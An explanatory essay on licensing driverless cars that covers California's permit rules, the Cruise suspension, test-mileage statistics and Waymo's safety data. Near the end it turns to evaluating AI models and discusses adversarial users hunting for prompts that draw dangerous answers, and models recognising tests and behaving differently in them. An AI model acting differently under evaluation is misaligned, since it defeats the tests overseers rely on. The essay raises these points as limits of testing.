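Every driverless permit is for a particular operational design domain, meaning the roads, areas, speeds, hours and weather in which the company has designed its vehicle to drive and the DMV permits it to. Cruise, then General Motors' driverless-car company, received a typical early permit in September 2021. It allowed Cruise to provide commercial services on surface streets in designated parts of San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour, in weather no worse than light rain or light fog.

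The company proposes the domain, and the DMV accepts or rejects it. The application must list the common conditions in which the vehicle cannot drive reliably, and explain how the vehicle detects bad weather and what it does next. The company must drive its test miles throughout the domain, so a bigger domain requires testing on more kinds of road, but not more test miles. For deployment, the company must also certify that the vehicles cannot drive themselves outside the domain. Cities within the domain receive a list of the roads and hours, but the DMV's rules give them no veto.

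How well a limit on weather or place works depends on what the car does when it reaches that limit. If fog comes down mid-trip, a driverless car must reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that makes a crash less likely. But a car that stops in a traffic lane may obstruct a fire engine behind it, even if its passenger is safe. The 2026 rules therefore require companies testing without a driver to submit monthly reports of every time a car got stuck in a lane and a human had to move it. For each incident, they must state how long the car stood there, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether it was on railway tracks.

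Lorries face tighter limits. They may use only routes that are legal for their size and weight, and must stay off local roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, except on a direct route between places such as depots and fuel stations. The DMV's stated reason was the complexity of residential neighbourhoods, school zones and city centres, so the rule concerns the people nearby and uses the speed limit as a rough measure of how many there are. Lorries also may not carry certain loads on any road, including bulk liquids in tankers and hazardous materials that require a warning placard, which could hurt people well beyond the lorry's path in a crash.

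### Changing a permit

A company with a driverless permit needs the DMV's approval before it changes the level of automation, the type of road, the geographic area, the days or hours of operation, the restricted conditions (to allow driving in heavy rain, for instance), or the make or model of vehicle, or raises the maximum speed by more than 15 miles per hour. The application requires an updated safety case and more test miles: 25,000 for a light vehicle, 10,000 for a low-speed one and 250,000 for a heavy one. A company still at the driverless testing stage must drive those miles with a safety driver in the seat.

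The list is simple to apply, but its requirements don't closely match the risk of each change. Adding Sundays to a permit requires the same 25,000 miles as adding a second city. Yet a company with Cruise's old limit of 30 miles per hour could go up to 45 without applying, as long as it kept to the same types of road, even though a car at 45 hits with more than twice the energy. Covington expects the extra mileage and paperwork to become a substantial burden and advises companies to allow for the delay when they plan technical changes.

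A software update that changes how a driverless car judges a gap in traffic needs no separate approval from the DMV if the car keeps to the same streets and hours. A company must tell the DMV which software version its test vehicles run when it applies, and it can lose a deployment permit for adding self-driving functions it never disclosed. The DMV had proposed that companies submit a revised safety case within 10 business days of any material change, but it dropped the idea after commenters said that "material" was unclear and the work burdensome. Testing permits come up for renewal every two years, with a fresh safety case, but a deployment permit lasts until the company surrenders it or the DMV takes it away. A deployed fleet could therefore replace most of its driving software over several years without a new review, unless the DMV asked for one.

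### Powers over a fleet already on the road

Before 2026, the DMV's formal choices after an incident were mostly to do nothing or to suspend the permit. It can now also restrict operations by cutting the number of vehicles in an area, shrinking the operational design domain by place, road type or weather, shortening the hours, or requiring a person in the vehicle. The DMV's announcement also mentions speed limits, which the regulation does not list, but the regulation's list is expressly open-ended. The company gets the restriction lifted by submitting data showing that it has fixed the problem.

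The DMV must normally give 15 days' notice before it suspends a testing permit and 30 days' notice before it suspends or restricts a deployment permit. It can act immediately if it finds an imminent hazard, defined as a substantial likelihood that someone will be severely injured, or that an injury will be made worse, before an investigation could finish. A company with a deployment permit can then demand a hearing within 21 days, but the suspension or restriction remains in force in the meantime.

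The emergency provisions took effect on July 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation. They let emergency officials send a company an electronic message that marks off an area, such as the blocks around a fire. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area, though a car boxed in by traffic may take longer to get out. Companies must also answer a dedicated emergency telephone line within 30 seconds. These duties apply to light vehicles, but lorry operators need a similar telephone line.

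Police can now issue a Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, for example by running a red light. The manufacturer must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent because the driving looked dangerous. The regulation attaches no fine to the notice, although ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026) compares it to an ordinary ticket. Instead, the DMV can act through the company's permit. Repeated notices for the same manoeuvre give the DMV a reason to demand the company's video and, if the explanation is poor, to restrict its fleet.

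### The Cruise suspension

The best-known use of these powers came under the older rules. In August 2023 a Cruise robotaxi collided with a fire engine in San Francisco, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet during the investigation. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night.

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car with nobody inside. The human driver fled. The Cruise car braked hard but struck her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to pull over after a minor side collision, so it set off again with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to seven miles per hour, before stopping. She survived with severe injuries.

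Cruise's first public account focused on the driver who had fled. It didn't mention the dragging, and the video clip the company showed journalists ended before the dragging began. Cruise staff met the DMV the next day. According to the DMV, they showed a video that ended at the first stop and did not mention that the car had then moved again, which officials learned from another agency. The DMV asked for the full recording and received it on October 13. Cruise maintained that it had shown the complete video at the meeting.

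On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and for driverless testing, effective immediately. It found that the cars were unsafe for the public and posed an unreasonable risk, and that Cruise had misrepresented information about the safety of its technology. The company kept its permit to test with a safety driver.

In January 2024, a law firm hired by Cruise reported that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the October 3 meetings with regulators. Staff had planned to play the whole video without explaining it, but a bad internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing all of it, and nobody at Cruise described the dragging aloud. The firm found poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that employees had set out to deceive them. Federal prosecutors examined a written report to the National Highway Traffic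 Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, that also left out the dragging. In November 2024, Cruise admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. It had withdrawn its driverless cars across the country within days of the suspension, and it never resumed carrying passengers without a driver. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

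More test miles would probably not have prevented this. Cruise's cars had already driven several million miles without a driver, many times what the rules require even now. The car was also within its operational design domain, on a city street at a permitted hour and in permitted weather. A domain describes the surroundings a car can expect, but it cannot rule out an event as unusual as a person being thrown under the front wheels. The software misclassified the event as an ordinary collision and responded as it would to one.

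Several of the 2026 rules address what went wrong at Cruise, though they don't name the company. The DMV can now order a company to halve its fleet instead of having to ask. It can also formally request information, including video, which the company must provide in full, and it can now suspend a company that doesn't respond. The safety case must explain what the company does for the people involved in a crash and how it informs the authorities. Misrepresenting safety information remains a ground for immediate suspension, as it was in 2023.

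The rules still don't guarantee a record of what happens after a collision, which is when the worst part of the Cruise case occurred. They require every vehicle to keep its sensor data for at least the 30 seconds before a collision. The DMV can ask for later footage, but the company may not have kept it.

### The dispute over fixed mileage

Companies have complained, with some justification, that the mileage thresholds are arbitrary. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* says that California will be the only state to require a set number of test miles for a permit, and cites research suggesting that a company would need hundreds of millions of miles, or even hundreds of billions, to demonstrate safety from deaths and injuries. Both 50,000 and 500,000 miles are tiny by comparison. Mileage also doesn't measure how difficult the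 driving was. A company could drive most of its 50,000 miles on quiet roads at quiet hours and still drive a little in every part of its domain.

In its published reasons, the DMV treats the miles as evidence about particular roads. Test driving produces records of crashes, hard braking and system failures, which officials read alongside the safety case. Out-of-state miles count only if they give a reliable basis for judging performance in California. The DMV requires testing with a safety driver first so that a human can catch the early mistakes. These are good reasons to require testing where the cars will run, but they don't explain why the requirement should be 50,000 miles and not 30,000 or 80,000, or why a company should get credit for miles on a motorway in Texas but not on a street in Arizona.

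A fixed number has practical advantages, as Clifford Beck argued about reactor distances. A company can plan around 50,000 test miles, and an official can check them without making a judgment. Without a minimum, an applicant with good lawyers might argue the testing down to almost nothing. But a company that has met the threshold may treat it as proof of safety, a danger the AEC's advisers also saw in Beck's numbers.

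The records will probably matter more than the total, and the DMV has changed what goes into them. It used to collect reports of every "disengagement", meaning each time the automated system switched off. It dropped these reports because they included routine and precautionary interventions and gave it little information about safety. Companies now report each time a test driver took over because the system had failed. This should give a clearer picture of the failures, but the company must decide why the driver took over, and it has an interest in the answer.

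Some in the industry supported the new regime. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that a vice president of Kodiak, a developer of driverless lorries, thanked the DMV for its care and welcomed the strong state oversight. Kodiak stood to gain a new market. The Teamsters, the union that represents many lorry drivers, promised to sue.

### Britain and Texas

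Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, requires the government to write a statement of safety principles that aims for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a harder test than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. If all drivers together had 10 crashes per million miles, for example, and the careful ones had six, a car with eight would beat the average but fail this test. It is also harder to measure, because police and insurers record crashes by all kinds of drivers and nobody keeps a separate count for the careful and competent.

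Like an operational design domain, a British authorisation specifies the locations and circumstances in which a vehicle may drive itself. The British scheme goes further than California's in specifying who is responsible for the driving. A company is legally responsible for how the vehicle behaves, and a person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for how the car drove while the system was in control. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information or give false information, with a heavier penalty if this leads to death or serious injury. Most of this is not yet in operation. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027 and would bring forward permits for small pilot services with no safety driver to spring 2026.

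Texas has asked for much less. A 2017 law let companies run vehicles with nobody inside if the vehicles could obey traffic law and had insurance and a recording device, and it barred cities from adding their own rules. Companies needed no special state permit. A 2025 law requires state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles, and the state set the requirement to start in 2026. To get the authorisation, a company states that its vehicles meet the legal conditions and can stop safely if the system fails, and it supplies a plan for police and fire crews. There is no minimum mileage and no three-stage sequence. The state can restrict or withdraw the authorisation, as it could a licence, but before the first trip it works more like a registration, and serious scrutiny comes later if something goes wrong.

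Developers of driverless lorries have responded to the difference between states' rules. Aurora was running its lorries in Texas while California still banned them. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* says that California, though home to several companies in the industry, had lost considerable ground to Texas and Arizona. This is good evidence that the rules affect where companies go, but it is little help in judging which state has the safer roads, because a lorry on a Texan motorway and a taxi in San Francisco face very different hazards.

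### The federal layer

The federal government regulates the vehicle and leaves most regulation of driving to the states. NHTSA sets safety standards for things like brakes, mirrors and airbags, and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply. No federal official has to approve an automated driving system before it goes on sale. But NHTSA wrote many of its standards for cars with a human driver, so a vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals may need an exemption. The main exemption for commercial use covers no more than 2,500 vehicles a year from each manufacturer. NHTSA promised in 2025 to decide applications faster, and that August it allowed Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, to demonstrate vehicles that have no manual controls. California accepts such exemptions but requires the company to show them.

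The boundary between federal and state authority is disputed. California's rules require a two-way voice link for emergency crews and a cabin light that shows when the system is driving. Covington thinks these requirements may intrude on vehicle design, and that federal law could preempt (override) them.

The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill that was before Congress in May 2026 with uncertain prospects, would go much further. According to Sidley, it would stop states from restricting the introduction of an automated driving system once its manufacturer has developed a safety case. California now also requires a safety case, but its DMV reads it and can refuse the permit.

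## How much testing would show that a system is dependable enough?

California's 50,000-mile stages specify how far a company must drive, but not what a clean record over that distance would prove. If a test has no failures, statisticians can work this out with a short calculation.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose that a car has the same small chance, p, of failing in every mile, and that one mile has no effect on the next. Its chance of completing one mile without a failure is 1 − p, and its chance of completing n miles is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the more surprising a clean run becomes. By convention, the 95 percent upper limit on p is the value at which a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance:

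(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 50,000 miles without a failure, the limit is three failures in 50,000 miles, or one in about 16,700. That is a weak result for a car. American drivers have a reported crash about once every 526,000 miles, according to the 2013 figures used in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND (Kalra and Paddock, 2016). A car that crashed ten times as often as they do would still have a 39 percent chance of finishing 50,000 miles without a crash.

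The 95 percent means that a car worse than the limit would produce a clean record at most one time in 20. The chance that this car is better than the limit is not necessarily 95 percent, because it also depends on how likely that was before testing.

Deaths are much rarer than crashes. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, and 3 divided by that rate is about 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving nonstop at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, Google's fleet had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million miles. Kalra (2016) noted in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars could cover the distance in six weeks. However, putting that many cars on the road would already amount to deploying them.

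The 275 million miles must also be free of deaths. One death raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7 and the required distance to about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars are better than human drivers, rather than just no worse, takes even more miles. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's results, all at 95 percent confidence.

| What the company wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
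|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate (no failures in the test) | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20 percent below the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

At the distance in the last row, a car that really is 20 percent better has an 80 percent chance of passing. If the car reduces deaths by only 5 percent, the distance required is 215 billion miles. Larger differences are easier to detect, so a mediocre car is harder to judge than a very good or very bad one.

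In a mailing-list reply, the software safety specialist Peter Bishop (2016) argued for counting crashes rather than deaths, because seat belts and airbags will go on preventing deaths whoever is driving. A hundred cars could then complete the testing in a year by driving 10,000 miles each. This works if a driverless car's crashes are about as deadly as a human driver's. The Cruise car that dragged a woman under its wheels is a reason to doubt that, since a human driver would probably have stopped and looked.

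### Failure rates too low to test

Aircraft software has to meet a much harder standard. The figure engineers quote most often for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure. An aircraft has many critical systems, so the target failure rate for each one has to be very low.

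By the formula, a test with no failures would have to last three billion hours, or about 340,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) took a target ten times as strict, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a whole ten-hour flight. They calculated that a tester should expect to wait 1.14 million years for a single failure with one copy of the system on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. They thought cost would rarely allow more than ten copies.

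Programmers fix software faults as they appear, and statistical models can use the lengthening gaps between failures to predict how reliable the program will become. Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an earlier experiment. In one, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. They extended the trend and found that programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Estimates for the other five programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even on the generous assumption that the trend continued indefinitely.

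Testing finds the frequent faults first, so the remaining faults are rare. Each takes longer to find, and removing it helps less. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a military-style command and control system in which nearly 12 times as much testing made the average time between failures less than four times as long. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly worse than the old one, so the count of failure-free running has to restart after each fix.

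Testing is more practical for systems that receive inputs much less often in use than a laboratory can supply them. If a program receives one input a day in use and a laboratory can run ten a second, Butler and Finelli's table gives an expected test time of about 16 months. An emergency shutdown system that rarely has to act may come close to this. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs every second, so testing it at that laboratory rate would be no faster than using it. The same is true of a car's software.

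Neither paper claims that such dependability is impossible. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches, which reportedly kept to a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Engineers knew this from years of service by very many switches, but a licensing authority has to decide before a system has such a record. An observer who knows only that a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing can give it only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing.

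### Adding what engineers already know

Engineers usually know something about a system besides its test results, from simulation, from inspecting the design, or from earlier products. Bayesian statistics combines the two by assigning a probability to each possible failure rate before the test, then updating those probabilities with the results. This is risky when failures are very rare, because the test adds little information and a convenient guess about the starting probabilities can decide the result.

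Conservative Bayesian inference, as used in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), requires engineers to state only what they can defend, for example that they are 90 percent confident that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers, as measured by deaths. The method then assumes the worst about everything they left unstated. Here, the worst case is that, if the car is not that safe, it is barely more dangerous than a human driver, because such a car would be the hardest to catch in a test.

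The calculation then compares two cars. Before the test, the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of the very safe one. Over 69 million miles, the very safe car has about a 99 percent chance of causing no deaths, and the other has about a 47 percent chance. If nobody dies, the odds become

9 × (0.99 / 0.47) ≈ 19 to 1

which is 95 percent confidence. The engineers needed 69 million miles where Kalra and Paddock's method needs 275 million. If they had been only 10 percent confident at the start, they would have needed 476 million. At 50 percent, the same formula gives about 273 million, close to the ordinary answer.

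Engineers who started at 95 percent confidence would need no test miles, because the odds would already be 19 to 1. Much of the argument therefore rests on the starting confidence rather than on road testing, and a regulator who accepts the result has to examine where that confidence came from. Zhao and colleagues suggest it could come from a simple safety system, separate from the main driving software, that stops the car when something goes wrong and that engineers can check by conventional methods. A good track record provides only limited confidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has produced a sufficiently dependable product n times out of n, an observer with no other information should give it a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of doing so the next time. After ten successes, there is still a one in 12 chance that the next product will not be dependable enough.

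The saving also disappears quickly if someone is killed. The worse car is about 100 times as likely to cause a death in a given mile, so a death is strong evidence against the engineers' original belief. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a company that has had one death needs 3.9 billion miles to show a rate of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles, even with the 90 percent starting confidence. Two standard Bayesian methods require about 1 billion miles, but they reach that lower figure by assuming things about the car that nobody has established.

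### Three assumptions that fail on the road

All these calculations assume that **the test setting matches the deployment setting**. Littlewood and Strigini say that nobody knows how to convert a program's reliability in one environment into a figure for another. Zhao and colleagues show that even a little doubt about the match increases the testing needed. Suppose a car has driven the 69 million clean miles in one city, and the company is 99 percent confident that a second city is no more dangerous for it. The car needs about 19 million clean miles in the second city to reach the same 95 percent confidence there. If the company is only 80 percent confident, the car needs about 170 million, more than twice what the first city required, because the strong evidence about the car's design applied to the first city and is linked to the second only by a weaker comparison.

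The calculations also assume that **the software stays the same**. The figures for the two cities also apply to an update, with the old version as the first city and the new version as the second. A company that updates its cars every few weeks would never finish testing a version before replacing it. In practice, the company assumes that each version is at least as good as the last, and a regulator can ask for evidence of that.

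Finally, they assume that **failures are independent**, so that every mile is a fresh trial. Suppose a company covers 50,000 miles by driving 500 one-mile stretches 100 times each. If the car always behaves the same way on the same stretch, the company has run only 500 trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from one in 16,700 miles to one in 167. Real driving falls in between, because traffic and light change even when the road doesn't. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the conservative method to tests that may resemble one another. It finds that more testing is needed after several failures in a row than after the same number of scattered failures.

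### Waymo's 271 million miles

The largest body of evidence on driverless cars comes from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in the five areas it analyses: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes with those human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault. The counts below are approximate, calculated from its published percentages and the number of crashes it says it avoided.

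| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 185 | 1,025 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 435 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, crashes that injured pedestrians, who never agreed to ride in a robotaxi, were 93 percent rarer with Waymo's cars than with human drivers, and crashes that injured cyclists were 86 percent rarer.

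Chance cannot explain a gap this wide. Waymo had three serious crashes, and the 95 percent upper limit for a count of three is about eight, still some 86 percent below the 58 expected of human drivers. The main uncertainty is in the 58, because nobody can observe the crashes that human drivers would have had.

Waymo builds this benchmark from police reports and estimates of how far people drive. It adjusts for where its cars go and for the type of road, and it leaves out freeways. It also adds a 32 percent correction for injury crashes that people never report to the police, because Waymo must report its own crashes to the federal regulator, NHTSA. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be roughly three-quarters.

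Other differences are harder to correct for. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* reports that it hardly ever snows where Waymo's cars drive, and that the comparison can't fully allow for the time of day. The cars often travel empty between trips, so fewer people are inside to be hurt. Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) add that the human benchmark includes old cars without modern safety equipment, so part of the gap may be due to automatic emergency braking. This objection has some force against the claim that the software drives better than a person, but less against the claim that a street is safer with Waymo's cars on it than with the cars people actually own.

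Waymo did this analysis itself. It says the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* accepted an earlier version, which covered 56.7 million miles. The best outside check is a July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. It covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026), and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. In Austin, however, their overall crash rate was 4 percent higher. The study supports Waymo's results, but it covers less than a fifth as many miles as Waymo's newer analysis. The institute's president, David Harkey, warned that the current data collection system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

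Deaths are still too rare to judge Waymo's safety by. At the national rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths over Waymo's distance. Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires 275 million miles without a death, and Waymo has driven almost that far, but with at least one death. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of one of its cars, fell, and was hit by another driver, who fled, according to *Data*, an article on Tucson.com. The Waymo car may have done nothing wrong, but the company's method counts crashes regardless of fault. Even if this were the only death, the upper limit on Waymo's rate would be about 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, which is above the national average. That average includes rural roads and freeways, so it's a poor benchmark for city streets.

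The evidence from a single city can be just as weak. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) reports that, in the version of the analysis that ended in March 2026, Waymo had no serious crashes in Atlanta, while human drivers would have had about 1.2 over the same distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 30 percent chance of having no serious crashes over that distance.

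At Waymo's current rate of about 4 million miles a week, it would take more than 50 years to drive the 11 billion miles needed to detect a 20 percent reduction in deaths. A reduction as large as the one in serious injuries could be detected much sooner. Waymo's total mileage also combines every version of the software since 2019, so a regulator deciding about the next version would want to know how much of that evidence still applies.

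### The school buses

In the United States, drivers in both directions must usually stop when a school bus puts out its stop sign and flashes its red lights. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past stopped buses. The school district in Austin counted at least 19 cases in a few months, including one in which a child was still in the road. Waymo updated its software in November, but the district recorded more violations afterwards. In December, Waymo filed a recall with NHTSA covering 3,067 vehicles. The recall was a software update. The district reported further violations even after that, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board opened an inquiry.

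None of these cars hit a child, so the violations added nothing to Waymo's injury figures. Suppose, for illustration, that a car meets a stopped school bus once in 10,000 miles, passes it illegally one time in ten, and hits a child on one of every 1,000 illegal passes. It would hit one child per 100 million miles. Human drivers in Waymo's benchmark have more than 370 injury crashes over that distance, so the fault would not be noticeable in the average injury rate. But it would be a serious new danger to children who take the bus, on a journey that the law specially protects.

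Because an average weights each situation by how often it occurs, a car can earn an excellent record on ordinary streets while failing regularly in a situation that makes up a tiny share of its miles. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that company dashboards can understate such unusual cases, Infobae reports. To find them, a regulator has to count encounters instead of miles. If Waymo's cars met 300 stopped school buses and stopped for every one, the formula would put the upper limit at one violation in 100 encounters. A test track could provide those 300 encounters in a few weeks, although they would count as fewer than 300 independent trials if they all looked alike.

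Freeway construction zones are another example. In May 2026, Waymo paused freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handled these zones. The federal data included no Waymo crashes in Phoenix connected with freeway construction, so the company was acting on something other than its crash record.

### How long a task an AI model can finish

General-purpose AI models have no unit of testing equivalent to a mile driven. The best-known measure of their ability to complete longer tasks comes from METR, a research organisation in California that tests AI models. METR gives a model tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do each one. It then fits a curve to the results to estimate the task length at which the model has a 50% success rate. Task length is measured in human working time, and the model may be much faster.

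METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this figure at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. In May, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, but it regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable because its current test set has too few tasks that long.

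A 50 percent success rate is too low for any regulator to license a system, but METR also reports the much shorter length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, on an older set of tasks, it estimated that the model could complete tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes half the time, but tasks of only 27 minutes 80 percent of the time. The longer figure was very uncertain, with a 95 percent range from under two hours to over 20 hours. Both lengths have been growing quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimates that the 80 percent length doubles every 4.2 months.

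Even 80 percent is far below what a high-consequence system needs. METR's curve gives the chance of success as a smooth function of the logarithm of task length. Extending the curve through the two November figures implies that the model would reach 99 percent success only on tasks that take a person about seven seconds or less. That figure is an extrapolation rather than a measurement, because it lies far outside the range where the curve has much support. Still, it shows that knowing the task length at which a model succeeds half the time reveals little about the rare failures that matter to a regulator.

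### Why a capability score is not a failure rate

METR's measure counts a finished programming task as a success and an unfinished one as a failure. But failing to finish a task usually does no harm, while finishing one may do a great deal, for instance if the task is to break into a hospital's computers. A higher score can therefore mean a higher risk from misuse. For accidents, the score gives little information about what happens when a model goes wrong, such as whether it stops to ask for help or deletes the database.

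A developer could instead count dangerous answers directly. Suppose it tries 10,000 typical requests and the model never gives a dangerous answer. The formula puts the upper limit on the rate of dangerous answers at about one in 3,300. If the public makes 100 million requests a day, the model could still be giving as many as 30,000 dangerous answers a day. A bigger test would reduce this number, and developers can test software far faster than anyone can drive a car.

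Adversarial users are a harder problem. The formula is valid only if the requests in the test are a fair sample of the requests in use, but someone who wants a dangerous answer will search for wording that produces one. If the true failure rate were at the upper limit, an attacker who made 10,000 random attempts, as many as the developer did, would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers learn from each refusal, so they probably need fewer attempts. Once one of them publishes a method that works, anyone can copy it, and the failure rate when they use it may be close to 100 percent. This is less of a problem for road tests, because pedestrians rarely look for ways to make a car's software fail.

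Test results are also weaker evidence of dependability if a model can distinguish tests from real use. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected the official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have revealed the problem. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, because developers train models on exercises that resemble tests.

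Models have some ability to tell tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to sort transcripts of the two. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and a group of people scored 0.92. Recognising a test isn't the same as behaving differently in one, and newer models may do better or worse at both. But if a model does behave differently, the 3/n limit applies only to its behaviour when it believes it is being tested, however large n is. Developers can make tests more realistic or replay requests from actual users. They can also monitor the model after release, but by then the public is already using it.

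## What does a safety case add to test results?

A test shows how a system behaved during the test. Before anyone relies on the result, someone has to explain why the system should behave the same way in use and why the tests covered the dangers that matter. A safety case gives this explanation for one stated use in one stated setting.

In a safety case for an office lift, the owner claims that the lift will not fall with people inside. The evidence includes tests in which the emergency brakes, which grip the guide rails, held twice the permitted load. The argument linking this evidence to the claim is that the brakes will hold if the cable snaps. It assumes, for instance, that a mechanic services the brakes every year. A good safety case also records and answers the doubts that could defeat it. The tests may have used new brakes when the building's are 20 years old, which would make the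 evidence weaker than it looks. Or a fire could both snap the cable and warp the rails, in which case the argument would fail even though every test result was accurate.

### From reactors to oil platforms

Britain began licensing commercial nuclear sites after a fire at its Windscale reactor in 1957, and site operators must justify the safety of their plants in writing. The North Sea oil industry adopted this method after a worse accident on the Piper Alpha platform. On July 6, 1988, the night crew started a pump without knowing that the day crew had removed its safety valve. Fuel leaked and exploded, the fire spread, and 167 people died.

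A government inspector had visited the platform the month before. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found such inspections too superficial to test how the company managed safety. In 1990 he recommended that every offshore operator prepare a safety case, and regulations of 1992 allowed operators to work in British waters only if the regulator had accepted one. An inspector with a general rulebook can spot a missing handrail but will struggle to see how one platform's pumps, pipes and shift handovers might fail together. The operator has to explain those risks because it knows most about them.

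### A shuttle on one route

Suppose a private university wants to run a driverless 12-seat shuttle between its campus and a railway station two miles away. California bans most driverless buses, but Sidley notes an exception for those that carry no more than 15 passengers and are run by a public body or private university. The shuttle will run in daylight at up to 15 miles per hour. The university claims the shuttle is no more likely to kill or seriously injure anyone than the minibus it replaces.

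Part of the argument is that the shuttle can stop before it reaches a person in its path. The distance it needs is

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking rate)

At 15 miles per hour (6.7 metres per second), with a half-second reaction time and gentle braking of 3 metres per second squared, the shuttle needs about 11 metres to stop. Nobody may park along the route, and a survey shows that the sensors can see the road and pavement for at least 20 metres ahead everywhere. The shuttle detected the pedestrian in all 3,000 staged crossings. By the 3/n formula, it misses at most about one pedestrian in 1,000, provided that real pedestrians resemble the staged ones.

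The university then decides to extend the route to a hospital. The new stretch has a bend with a hedge, a railway crossing and a left turn across traffic moving at 40 miles per hour. The shuttle will now travel at up to 25 miles per hour to avoid holding up other vehicles.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Assumption | On the new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shuttle can stop for a person ahead | Brake tests, 3,000 staged crossings | It can see at least 20 metres ahead | Fails: it needs 26 metres at 25 mph, and the hedge cuts the view to 20 |
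| It never crosses fast traffic | Route survey | The roads stay as surveyed | Fails at the left turn |
| If the software fails, a separate system stops the shuttle | 500 simulated faults on a closed track | It is safe to stop anywhere | Fails on the railway crossing, although the system still works |
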